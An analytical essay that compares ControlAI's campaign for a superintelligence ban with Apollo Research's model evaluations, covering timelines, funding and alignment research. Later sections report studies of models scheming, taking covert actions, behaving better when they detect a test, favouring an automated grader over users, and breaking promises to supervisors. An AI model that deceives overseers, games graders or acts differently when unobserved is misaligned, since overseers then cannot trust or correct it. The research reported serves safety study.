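Leahy thinks competition can drive the race even if no one involved has bad intentions. A company that slows down by itself drops out, and someone less worried takes its place. Researchers who are frightened enough leave, so outsiders can infer very little about the risk from the calm of those who remain. On this view, the usual defence, that a careful company should build AGI before a careless one does, is what keeps the race going. Leahy said that if he were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, he would go to the president and ask for help in stopping everyone at once, since no company can do it alone.

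He thought humanity should decide democratically whether to build AGI, and that neither he nor any private company had the right to make that choice. He did not say that AGI must never exist.

### What the ban would forbid

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes superintelligence as AI that is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous, and able to overpower a country's national security institutions. This description is weak as a legal test, because an inspector might not be able to confirm that a system meets it until the system exists.

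*A Narrow Path*, the policy plan that Miotti and several co-authors published in October 2024, deals with this by also forbidding some of the steps towards superintelligence. For 20 years it would prohibit superintelligence, AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can escape the computing environment their developers put them in. It would also require developers to show what a system cannot do before they run it, and use licences to limit how generally capable models could become.

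The rule against AI improving AI covers automated AI research. It is a separate rule because a company whose models design their own successors could move from a permitted system to a forbidden one before any regulator reacted. The rule would also affect the companies early. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that the self-improving systems it was developing could make humans more likely to lose control of AI, and said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* pointed out that wanting the option is different from asking for a pause, and took the vague wording as a sign that companies would not lead a slowdown.

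The campaigners would keep specialised AI for science or medicine legal, and they expect powerful AI to disrupt society even under a ban. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour accept in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (2026) that a ban would, at a minimum, significantly slow the improvement of general-purpose AI and mean giving up economic and military advantages. They are unsure whether anyone should eventually build superintelligence under better institutions, but they regard a ban as the precondition for trying.

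Under Miotti's proposal, national governments would enforce the treaty by preventing development on their own territory and checking on each other, a "trust but verify" arrangement borrowed from nuclear arms control. They would respond to a non-member's project with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He thinks they could detect such a project early because the supply chain is so narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, mostly to Nvidia's designs and with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make this kind of monitoring impossible within a few years.

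He is encouraged that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat more achievable than it is. Several countries have built nuclear weapons since then, and the world survived because they did not use them, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from building it even once.

### From a briefing to a treaty

ControlAI pursues this goal through its Direct Institutional Plan (DIP, 2025), which is to draft policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask them to take a position. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) says he came up with the plan after ControlAI had tried more traditional advocacy and could not tell what difference that was making.

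He divides political work into attention, information, persuasion and action, and says ControlAI skips persuasion because hardly anyone needs persuading that extinction is bad. In his experience, lawmakers haven't heard of superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it. His account and that of Miotti and colleagues together describe roughly the following route.

1. A staff member emails a lawmaker cold and gives a briefing in person.
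2. At the end, the staff member asks the lawmaker to support a campaign statement publicly. Each new name makes it a little safer for the next lawmaker to sign.
3. ControlAI encourages lawmakers it has briefed to raise the subject themselves, in a speech, article or interview. It counts only declarations that mention extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence.
4. Supporters press for hearings, debates, amendments and bills. ControlAI has drafted bills for Britain and the United States to show that such a law could be written.
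5. Ministers and officials, who actually conduct international negotiations, start hearing about the risk from parliament, the press, voters and their own families, until a ban becomes a national priority.
6. A few strongly motivated countries form a coalition, agree on a treaty and bring in the rest.

The fifth step requires widespread awareness, because a government will ignore a demand from one small faction. That awareness also has to be about extinction specifically, since general dislike of AI would produce half-measures. The authors cite the environmental movement as a cautionary example. They argue that it became hugely prominent but lost its focus and ended up opposing useful things such as nuclear power.

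An advantage of the early steps is that they can be counted. ControlAI compares them to a company's sales funnel and says that a recent graduate can take one number and try to raise it. The later steps matter more but are harder to count. A commenter on Alfour's post argued that information may be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that passing a law that stops people from making a lot of money would still require persuasion. Alfour replied that he was building a sequence of increasingly difficult public actions, and asked for a clearer definition of a "real" action.

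The British statement illustrates the gap. It mentions extinction and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker could sign it and still oppose a ban. As with the $15 minimum wage, the smaller request is honest for the reason the EA Forum commenter gave, because ControlAI says openly that it wants more.

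The campaigners also disagree with some of their sympathisers about which country has to move first. Miotti and colleagues would give priority to the G7, a group of large rich democracies, because it includes all the most powerful countries that they are confident can be influenced democratically. With more money they would expand to many other countries, since they cannot predict which governments will respond. Amadori has co-written a paper on how middle powers could begin with a binding agreement among themselves. In the comments on the $50 million plan, one supporter called the effort "US-led or bust" and said that Congress mostly derides even the EU's AI law. An author replied that two or three highly motivated middle powers could start the effort and let the United States take over the negotiations later.

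### What $50 million a year would buy

Miotti and colleagues estimate that a serious attempt would cost about $50 million a year. They call this figure very rough and don't fully itemise it, and it could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. They start from what a small staff has already done and work out what it would take to repeat that in all the G7 countries at once, with enough advertising for a sizeable share of Americans to remember the message.

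The money would pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months, and about six more for state legislatures. It would more than triple the size of the British operation and fund one as large as the current British one in each of the other G7 countries and at the EU's institutions. It would also cover policy researchers, local organisers and a team to approach journalists, academics and religious leaders. Another $5 million would put at least one advocate in many other countries, including almost all of the G20.

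Advertising takes $16 million of the budget. At a typical YouTube price of about $9 per thousand views, that buys nearly two billion views, though prices vary so much that the authors give a range of 700 million to 5.3 billion. They assume that a person must see a message seven to ten times to remember it. At the low end, ads spread evenly would reach each American adult only about three times, so the authors would instead concentrate them on a tenth of adults, reaching each about 30 times.

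ControlAI would then ask the people it had won over to write to their lawmakers. It has 180,000 email subscribers and thinks it could have two million supporters within a year. About 2% of recipients currently act on such an email, so one appeal to two million people would produce around 40,000 messages. The authors are confident the rate wouldn't fall tenfold, so they expect at least about 4,000. They think 4,000 messages aimed at a few swing states would be enough for the people around key politicians to notice.

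*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, as the plan was first titled on LessWrong, puts the chance of an international ban at about 10% with that budget and 30% with $500 million a year. These odds come "mostly by gut feeling", according to a footnote. One author explained in the LessWrong comments that two authors had guessed independently and reached similar estimates. He had first tried estimating the chance of clearing each obstacle in turn, but stopped because adding more obstacles can push the answer as low as you like.

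The footnote lists six obstacles. ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while growing extremely fast. Its cautious estimates, such as views per dollar, have to hold. The approach has to work at the new scale and keep attracting money. Extinction risk has to become a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments have to act on the right understanding of the problem. The major powers, including China, have to join the ban, or the countries behind it have to be strong enough to deter those that don't. To have a 10% chance overall, the campaign needs an average chance of about 68% of clearing each obstacle, given that it has cleared the others, which seems generous for the last three.

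Readers on LessWrong raised much the same objection. They asked for a record of accurate forecasts or, failing that, a different title, and the authors changed the title. The objection weakens the estimate more than the plan, because a donor who thinks extinction is likely could reasonably pay for a 1% chance of preventing it.

The campaigners think they can compete with far bigger campaigns because "approximately no one wants to die from ASI". American fights over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side has to outspend the other, but they expect almost no opposition. However, people could oppose them because they doubt the risk or believe that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. One commenter who had spoken to two state politicians found one easy to talk to and the other worried about winning the AI race.

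A more troubling objection is that awareness could speed up the race. A commenter argued that Elon Musk's early fear of AI helped bring about OpenAI, and that governments that learn AI could be a superweapon may want one. An author replied that Sam Altman was an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei a researcher, so each carried on with his usual job, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people and should lean towards caution. The commenter answered that a politician's usual job is to get power. The author then argued that mass awareness was necessary anyway, because everyone dies without a global ban and every plan for a ban that he had seen depended on it. Someone who thinks the companies have a fair chance of aligning their models has more to lose from a campaign that backfires than someone who believes that everyone dies without a ban.

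### Why politics comes before technical work

The campaigners are pessimistic about alignment, but their case for putting politics first doesn't depend entirely on that. Miotti argues that even if one brilliant scientist solved alignment, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. Miotti and colleagues add that experts disagree about every scheme for building superintelligence safely, and that most can agree only that it won't kill anyone if nobody builds it. That last point is true, but an expert can accept it without supporting a ban.

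Alfour goes further and treats technical work as a distraction. He writes that evaluations and interpretability are "not the bottleneck" while companies are racing. He thinks the AI safety community keeps producing respectable alternatives to telling the public about the risk of extinction. A worried investor can back Anthropic, and a worried engineer can join a lab's safety team or, if conflicts of interest bother them, an evaluation organisation. He calls this pattern "the Spectre" and says it has diverted money and talent for a decade. Apollo, as an independent evaluator, is the kind of organisation he is criticising.

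The campaigners also object that evaluations help companies delay regulation. Leahy compared calls for more evaluations to the tobacco industry asking for further studies of lung cancer before anyone regulated cigarettes. He said companies want voluntary commitments and technical standards they have written themselves. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented hacking ability, the Trump administration introduced voluntary pre-release reviews. Miotti argues that such reviews treat AI as a dangerous tool, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives.

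The tobacco comparison fits a developer that cites testing as a reason to delay regulation. It fits Apollo less well, because Apollo argued in 2023 for mandatory audits with legal consequences. By July 2026, however, Apollo no longer expected the law to arrive in time.

ControlAI's campaign also relies on evaluators' work. A critic on LessWrong, replying to Alfour, looked up five of the MPs who had signed the British statement and found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. Lake's speech drew heavily on Apollo's experiments. Another commenter thought years of technical work had given campaigners their best material, because they can now point to everything researchers tried and how it failed. Without that record, the companies could say that nobody yet knew whether the danger was real.

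### Whether ControlAI has been candid

The campaigners who accuse others of lying have faced scrutiny themselves, including over ControlAI's early campaigns. ControlAI ran three between October 2023 and mid-2024, one against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, called the deepfakes campaign misleading. He thought it exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that ControlAI's real motive was to slow AI down. If he was right about the motive, the campaign would count as a lie by Alfour's own definition, because it would have misled people about what the campaigners believed.

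Alfour denied it, saying that deepfakes make fraud and non-consensual pornography much easier, which most people find abhorrent whatever they think about extinction, and that Habryka had overlooked the fuller report behind the campaign page. Miotti and colleagues call the campaign "a sincere effort", and say that ControlAI has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024. But Alfour had written that ControlAI began with short campaigns, covering extinction "but also many other things", to get going financially. This suggests that ControlAI once made the kind of compromise with circumstances that he criticises in others, though it does not make the concern about deepfakes insincere.

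The distrust between the two men predated this exchange. In *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, Habryka and Alfour discussed an earlier request by Alfour that Habryka delete some comments on LessWrong. The request had contributed to Habryka's concerns about Conjecture.

In 2026 Miotti answered a broader charge, that ControlAI's leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had engaged in "strategic conflation" of existential risk from AI. He said they had talked about extinction for years and were among the first to do so in mainstream media. His examples included Leahy's address to the House of Lords in September 2023, *The Compendium* and *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, and testimony to Canadian parliamentary committees in 2025 and 2026. In a separate reply he said Habryka had been making vague accusations for years, and asked for specific examples with sources.

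The list shows that ControlAI's leaders did not hide their views on extinction. It is weaker evidence against the charge of conflation, because it has no entries between October 2023 and October 2024, the period that includes the deepfakes campaign. ControlAI's current work supports Miotti better. ControlAI discusses extinction on its homepage, and more than 130 lawmakers have backed campaigns that explicitly name the risk. Internally, it counts it as a failure if staff spend their time promoting worries about jobs or autonomous weapons.

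## How much time each bet assumes

ControlAI needs time to turn briefings into a treaty, and Apollo needs time to turn access into tests that developers act on. Judging by the two camps' published forecasts, a difference in how soon they expect powerful AI doesn't seem to explain why they chose differently.

### The dates they have given

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (January 2023), Leahy gave a "joke timeline" for AGI of about a 30% chance within four or five years, 50% by 2030 or 2035, and 99% by 2100. He set a high bar for AGI. A system would qualify if, when it encountered the problem of how proteins fold, it invented AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting their shapes. He thought the field was two to five insights short of that, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the network design behind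 modern language models.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, published his on 2 January 2025, as a personal view and not Apollo's. His median forecast went year by year:

- In 2025, AI reliably completes machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person two to four hours, and sometimes produces research fit for a conference workshop.
- In 2026, it manages eight-hour tasks and sometimes does novel research that a top conference would accept.
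- In 2027, an AI can replace a top researcher at a leading lab with no loss of ability.
- In 2028, AI companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers.
- In 2030, billions of AIs with superhuman general abilities work in every part of society, including politics and the military.

He thought it could also go faster, with AI replacing a top researcher by the end of 2025 or in 2026.

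Miotti told the podcaster Peter McCormack that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2030 and that some companies were aiming for it sooner, according to a summary republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. That is an earliest date and is little guide to when he thinks it most likely. Alfour's view is easiest to infer from the $50 million plan, in which Miotti and colleagues hope for a real chance of a ban "in the next few years". That schedule would be odd for anyone who expected superintelligence to take decades.

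These people's timelines look further apart than they are because they are forecasts of different things. Hobbhahn's 2027 date is for an AI that can do a researcher's job. His date for superhuman AI throughout society is 2030, which is also Miotti's earliest date for superintelligence and the start of Leahy's range for even odds of AGI. If anything, Hobbhahn, who works with the developers, published the shorter timeline. But he wrote two years after Leahy, and AI progressed quickly in that time, so Leahy may well have shortened his estimate since.

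They also treat uncertainty similarly. Hobbhahn wrote that people with longer timelines should still give his at least a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan. In 2022 Leahy ran Conjecture as if timelines were five years, because he thought even a 30% chance of that was worth acting on.

### How the forecasts have held up

Hobbhahn's entries for 2025 and 2026 are the easiest to check, and they look accurate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* tracks the length of software tasks that its Claude models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The figure was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. So Claude passed through Hobbhahn's two-to-four-hour range during 2025 and had passed eight hours by early 2026. METR put a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. However, METR's headline figure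 is the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time, which is a lower standard than the word "reliably" in Hobbhahn's entries.

He was right about research too. In April 2026 a team of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In September an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a machine-verified proof. That result is far above the standard of a good conference paper, though it is in mathematics,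 not machine learning.

Hobbhahn cited the proof in his Senate testimony that month, along with two figures from Anthropic. One comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test measures a narrow skill, since Anthropic fixed the goal in advance and speed is easy to measure. Anthropic says that Claude falls well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue, which is a large part of what a top researcher does.

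The other figure is the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude now leads, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic measured this. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. AI at least collaborated, the level below leading, on more than 90% of the work. None of the work was fully autonomous as of August, so Hobbhahn's faster scenario had not come true by then.

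The 26% figure counts work above a threshold, so it can rise sharply when a lot of work sits just below it, as seems to have happened here. It doesn't show that AI is a quarter of the way to replacing the researchers. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, do the grading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises that embedded outside evaluators will monitor such figures, which would make work like Apollo's directly relevant to the argument about dates.

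It is too early to judge Hobbhahn's forecast for 2027. He had based his timeline broadly on the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, now a member of Apollo's board, who testified at the same hearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028.

Leahy's forecast is harder to judge. His four or five years end between January 2027 and January 2028. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive were already invoking the arrival of AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas Leahy wanted a system that could invent AlphaFold. The recent mathematics probably comes closer to his test than anything that existed in 2023. Neither outcome would refute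 a 30% forecast. If AGI arrives inside the window, he was somewhat too cautious, and if it doesn't, that tells us little about how good his forecast was.

### Why little time supports both bets

In his post, Hobbhahn asks what he should tell a lab that says it will build AGI by 2027 and will follow his plan if the delay is no more than three months. He assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing, that there will be no major treaty or big new law in Britain or America, and that alignment research will produce no breakthroughs. He chose these assumptions because they are pessimistic, and says he would prefer a better-prepared world.

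At least two things then had to go right. The company had to keep its model from being stolen and from copying itself elsewhere. The first AI to greatly speed up alignment research also had to not be scheming successfully, because the plan was to use it to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year.

A developer could start on most of Hobbhahn's first-priority measures at once. It could keep its models' written reasoning readable, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary use, and monitor that reasoning and the models' actions in great detail. It could also work on "control", which means designing safeguards that would hold even if the model were scheming. Hobbhahn ranked interpretability and other fundamental research lower because he thought that, with two or three years left, it was too risky to bet on working out the fundamentals first. Most of the Conjecture people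 had come to Apollo to work on interpretability, so this ranking may help explain why the team later disappeared.

On these assumptions, the case for working with developers is strong. An evaluator who gets access next month can still change how a company monitors its models, but a treaty three years from signature would come too late. The slow pace of legislation so far also supports working with developers.

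But Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* can't show that short timelines rule out a ban, because it starts by assuming that there won't be one. His testimony to the Senate suggests that he doesn't treat that assumption as settled in practice. In the comments on the post, a reader called Akash pointed out that the plan leaves out many things people could do to make the US government more likely to step in. Akash thought the government's reaction was very uncertain and gave the Patriot Act, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, as an example of a sudden change in US policy. Another commenter, who had helped to write a treaty proposal, thought that enough alarm could produce a US-China agreement in anything from a few weeks to a year, which seems very optimistic.

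The campaigners assume the same dates, but their case rests on how hard alignment is. In 2022 Leahy thought people would certainly solve it given a hundred years, but he mostly doubted that they could do it in five. If he is right, even an evaluator who arrives in time will find a problem that nobody knows how to fix, and the most useful thing anyone can do is to get more time. Hobbhahn partly concedes this in his post. He expects alignment researchers to have only better versions of their present tools by the time AGI arrives, with none of the more ambitious methods good enough to rely on by itself.

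A ban may be needed quickly but still be slow to get. ControlAI's deadline is also tighter than Miotti's 2030 suggests. *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, so its rules would have to be in force before companies automate their research. Hobbhahn's timeline puts that automation in 2027 or 2028, so a campaign that hopes for a ban within "the next few years" could get one in that time and still be too late.

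### If there is more time

If AGI is instead 10 or 15 years away, evaluators could train staff, agree on standards and learn from the failures of many more models, and governments would have time to make audits compulsory, as Apollo wanted in 2023. But much of what evaluators learned might not carry over to later models. Apollo already says it can't predict what the next generation will do by testing current models, and there would be many generations in 10 years.

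If superintelligence is a long way off, a ban becomes easier to pass, because ControlAI would have time to repeat its British work in dozens of countries and to outlast governments that weren't interested. It also wouldn't need to change its request, since it would want the same ban whether superintelligence was three years away or 15. But the ban would probably be harder to enforce after a long wait, given Miotti's warning that monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

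Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each AGI timeline is and how much a given strategy would achieve if it came true. Someone who thinks AGI is probably far off might still work on the short scenarios because their effort would count for more there, and someone who expects it soon might work on the long ones for the same reason.

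### A worked example

The sum is easy to try, as long as nobody takes the numbers seriously. Every number in this example is invented.

Suppose dangerous AI arrives in one, three or six years, with equal probability. Suppose also that a working evaluation regime takes two years to build and then has a 30% chance of preventing disaster, provided developers act on its findings. A ban takes four years, and a campaign that has that long has a 50% chance of preventing disaster, which accounts for the chance that governments refuse. Neither approach reduces the risk until it is ready.

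| Arrival (invented) | Evaluation regime | Ban | Better bet if developers act on findings | Better bet if developers ignore findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | not ready, 0% | not ready, 0% | neither | neither |
| 3 years | ready, 30% | not ready, 0% | evaluation | neither |
| 6 years | ready, 30% | ready, 50% | ban | ban |

Averaged over the three dates, evaluation prevents disaster 20% of the time and the ban about 17%. Evaluation keeps that lead only if developers act on at least about five in six of the findings. If they act on half, evaluation falls to 10%, and if they act on none, it prevents no disasters on any of the three dates. The ban still has no advantage at the three-year date, because developers ignoring the findings doesn't make a treaty arrive sooner.

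The table leaves out how one bet could help the other. If a developer ignored an alarming result and the evaluator was free to publish it, the scandal might be what a campaign needed. If it cut the time needed for a ban from four years to two and a half, the ban would become the better bet for the three-year date. Half-finished work also matters, especially for the one-year date, where the table shows a draw, because an evaluator with partial access might catch one bad model, while a half-built coalition wouldn't stop any from being built.

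The arrival dates could also change. Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10% would significantly slow the race to automate research. In the example, a slowdown from three years to five would leave enough time for the ban and give the evaluators two more years of practice.

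## Whether alignment can be solved, and what testing can show

Extra time only helps if researchers can use it to make AI safer. Apollo's work is based on the assumption that they can. If a good test can measure signs of misalignment, a developer can change how it trains a model and test again to see whether the change helped. The campaigners think this works, at best, on models too weak to be very dangerous. They believe that no known method would control a superintelligence and that nobody will find one in time.

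Apollo doesn't claim to have such a method either. Hobbhahn said from the start that somebody would still have to solve alignment. The two sides disagree about whether experiments on today's models are a start on that problem or work on an easier one that is also called alignment.

### Why the campaigners expect alignment to fail

*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, argues that because nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, people can judge where AI is heading only by watching its abilities rise. Once AI can do everything a person can do at a computer, it can also do AI research, and *The Compendium* predicts that it will then quickly become superintelligent. A superintelligence could drive humans extinct out of indifference, as humans have done to many species without hating them.

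They think living safely alongside such systems would take "Nobel-prize-level breakthroughs", billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that resist scientific understanding. They suspect there isn't enough time for this and don't think current safety research is on track.

That describes the size of the job more than it explains why the job is hard. Conjecture's *An introduction to Alignment* (2023) gives three more specific reasons why ordinary engineering might fail:

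- A solution has to keep working as AI becomes more capable and takes on more responsibility. A safeguard that depends on the model being too weak to get round it will eventually stop working.
- Engineers normally learn from failures. If a powerful enough AI fails, there may be nobody left in a position to try again.
- AI reacts to what people do to it. A chemical sample behaves the same whether or not a chemist is watching, but a model may not.

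Hobbhahn's hope that audits could give researchers many attempts is a direct answer to the worry about learning from failures. Audits could do this if a misaligned model shows its faults while people can still stop it. A lot of experimental evidence, much of it from Apollo, has since supported the worry that AI reacts to its testers.

One reader of *The Compendium*'s announcement asked "Based on what?" and suggested that training a model to avoid problematic behaviour does generalise in practice, meaning that it carries over to situations the training didn't include. If alignment training generalises well, the campaigners' pessimism looks overdone. But if it works only on cases close to the training examples, nobody should expect it to hold for a system far more capable than any researchers have studied.

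In 2023 Conjecture wanted to buy time while it worked on the smaller problem of keeping AI below superintelligence. The technical half of this strategy was cognitive emulation, a plan to build limited systems that reason in steps a person can follow. The design avoided the scaling problem by not making AI more powerful, and it kept AI at a level where people could survive their mistakes.

It never became an alternative to the large models before Conjecture wound down in 2026, and the company's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far the research got. Conjecture was so short of money that its closure is weak evidence about whether such a design is possible. But the closure does leave the campaigners without a safe design of their own to offer.

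### From finding scheming to training against it

Apollo Research's best-known early experiment, published in December 2024, tested whether six frontier models could scheme at all. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* summarises the study, which looked for "in-context" scheming, where a model learns from the material it is given during the test both what its goal is and that this goal conflicts with what its developers want. The testers gave the model a task containing such a conflict and watched whether it deceived the people in charge or undermined their oversight. Several models did so when Apollo strongly nudged them to pursue a goal.

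This showed that models could scheme, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work without the nudge, and all six models are now long out of date. Still, people no longer had to argue about scheming purely in theory.

Another of Apollo's early ideas worked less well. Hobbhahn had hoped to get early warning of deception by testing separately for the things it requires, before any model had all of them. Apollo later reported that these tests were of limited use in predicting how models would do on its tests of scheming itself. That is a setback, and Apollo deserves credit for publishing the result.

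OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the next big study, which tried to reduce scheming as well as measure it. OpenAI and Apollo published the work that September. OpenAI did most of the training, and Apollo led the evaluations and analysis. Apollo also built training environments and got limited access to the written reasoning that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini produce before they act.

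The researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. They found them in o3, o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Covert actions are only a proxy for scheming, since a model can hide a mistake without having a larger plan.

Punishing a model when it is caught lying may teach it to lie more carefully. The researchers instead used deliberative alignment, training o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of written principles before acting. Under these principles, the model must not act covertly or deceive strategically, and must treat uncertain cases as violations. If it can't complete a task within the rules, it should refuse and openly raise the problem. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from principles would also behave well in situations it hadn't been trained for.

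To check this, different researchers independently built the test environments, using different methods and for different uses. The 26 evaluations included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI describes this as a roughly thirtyfold reduction and adds that rare but serious failures remained.

### What a fall from 1,300 to 40 proves

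At o3's rates, 10,000 test runs would include 1,300 covert actions before the training and 40 afterwards. That would be an excellent result if the runs were a fair sample of how the model behaves in real use, though 40 would still be too many for a system with access to anything important.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, complicates this result. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, the models took covert actions more often, and when they inserted such thoughts, the models did so less often. So these models behave better at least partly because they suspect a test. OpenAI also found that the anti-scheming training had made the models more aware of being tested. Some of the fall from 1,300 to 40 may therefore have happened because the model recognised more tests, without becoming more honest the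 rest of the time.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the trained model never acts covertly when it suspects a test, so all 40 covert actions come from runs in which it doesn't suspect one. The shares in the first column are invented.

| Runs the model takes for tests | Runs in which it suspects nothing | Covert actions | Rate when it suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
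| 50% | 5,000 | 40 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 97% | 300 | 40 | about 13% |

In the last row, the model is as deceptive as o3's original average whenever it thinks nobody is checking, and the training has only taught it to spot tests. For that to be true, the model would have to recognise a very high share of the tests. The share would have to be higher still if o3 already recognised many tests before the training, because its deception rate when it suspected nothing would then have started above 13%. So the training probably did some good. But nobody can work out from the score alone which row is right, and the deception rates in the rows differ by a factor of more than thirty.

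OpenAI also tested the trained model on an internal set of conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where a typical deception is falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. Deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently and warns against comparing it directly with the other results. It doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but lists evaluation awareness as one possible reason. Cutting deception by a little more than half is worthwhile, though much more modest than cutting it thirtyfold, and is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

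Evaluation awareness has been growing for reasons that have little to do with safety training. In the 2025 study, it also rose during ordinary reinforcement learning meant to make models more capable. Apollo Research reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of its evaluations, and in September that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong evaluation awareness. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, without giving a reason in its list of findings. In May, it found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen so far.

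Apollo's reassurances have also become weaker. In December 2025 it judged that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and outperformed people. In its published summaries for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, Apollo reported only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models it used for comparison. This is reassuring only if the earlier models were safe, and a long series of small increases in risk could pass every such comparison.

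### Behaving well for the grader

Evaluation awareness affects when a model behaves well. Reinforcement learning often uses an automated grader to score a model, and Apollo and OpenAI then studied whether the model learns to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it learned.

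In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model "believes" about the grader, meaning what it acts on as true. They trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers describing a world in which the grader had particular preferences. Stating those preferences in the prompt wouldn't have been enough, because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test.

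They began with matters of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In one copy's documents, the grader wanted double quotes and users wanted single ones. In a second copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't)

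A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The two preferences have to conflict because, in early trials without a conflict, a model that learned of one party's preference tended to treat it as shared by the others, so nobody could tell whose preference it was following.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a training run OpenAI had used to make o3 more capable. The grader's influence grew during the training, on average across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

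The researchers then tested whether the model would break a promise, a more serious matter than quotation marks. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish the task without it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

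The gap therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The change is even larger in odds, which the study uses for its coding results because percentages get squeezed near 0 and 100. The belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70.

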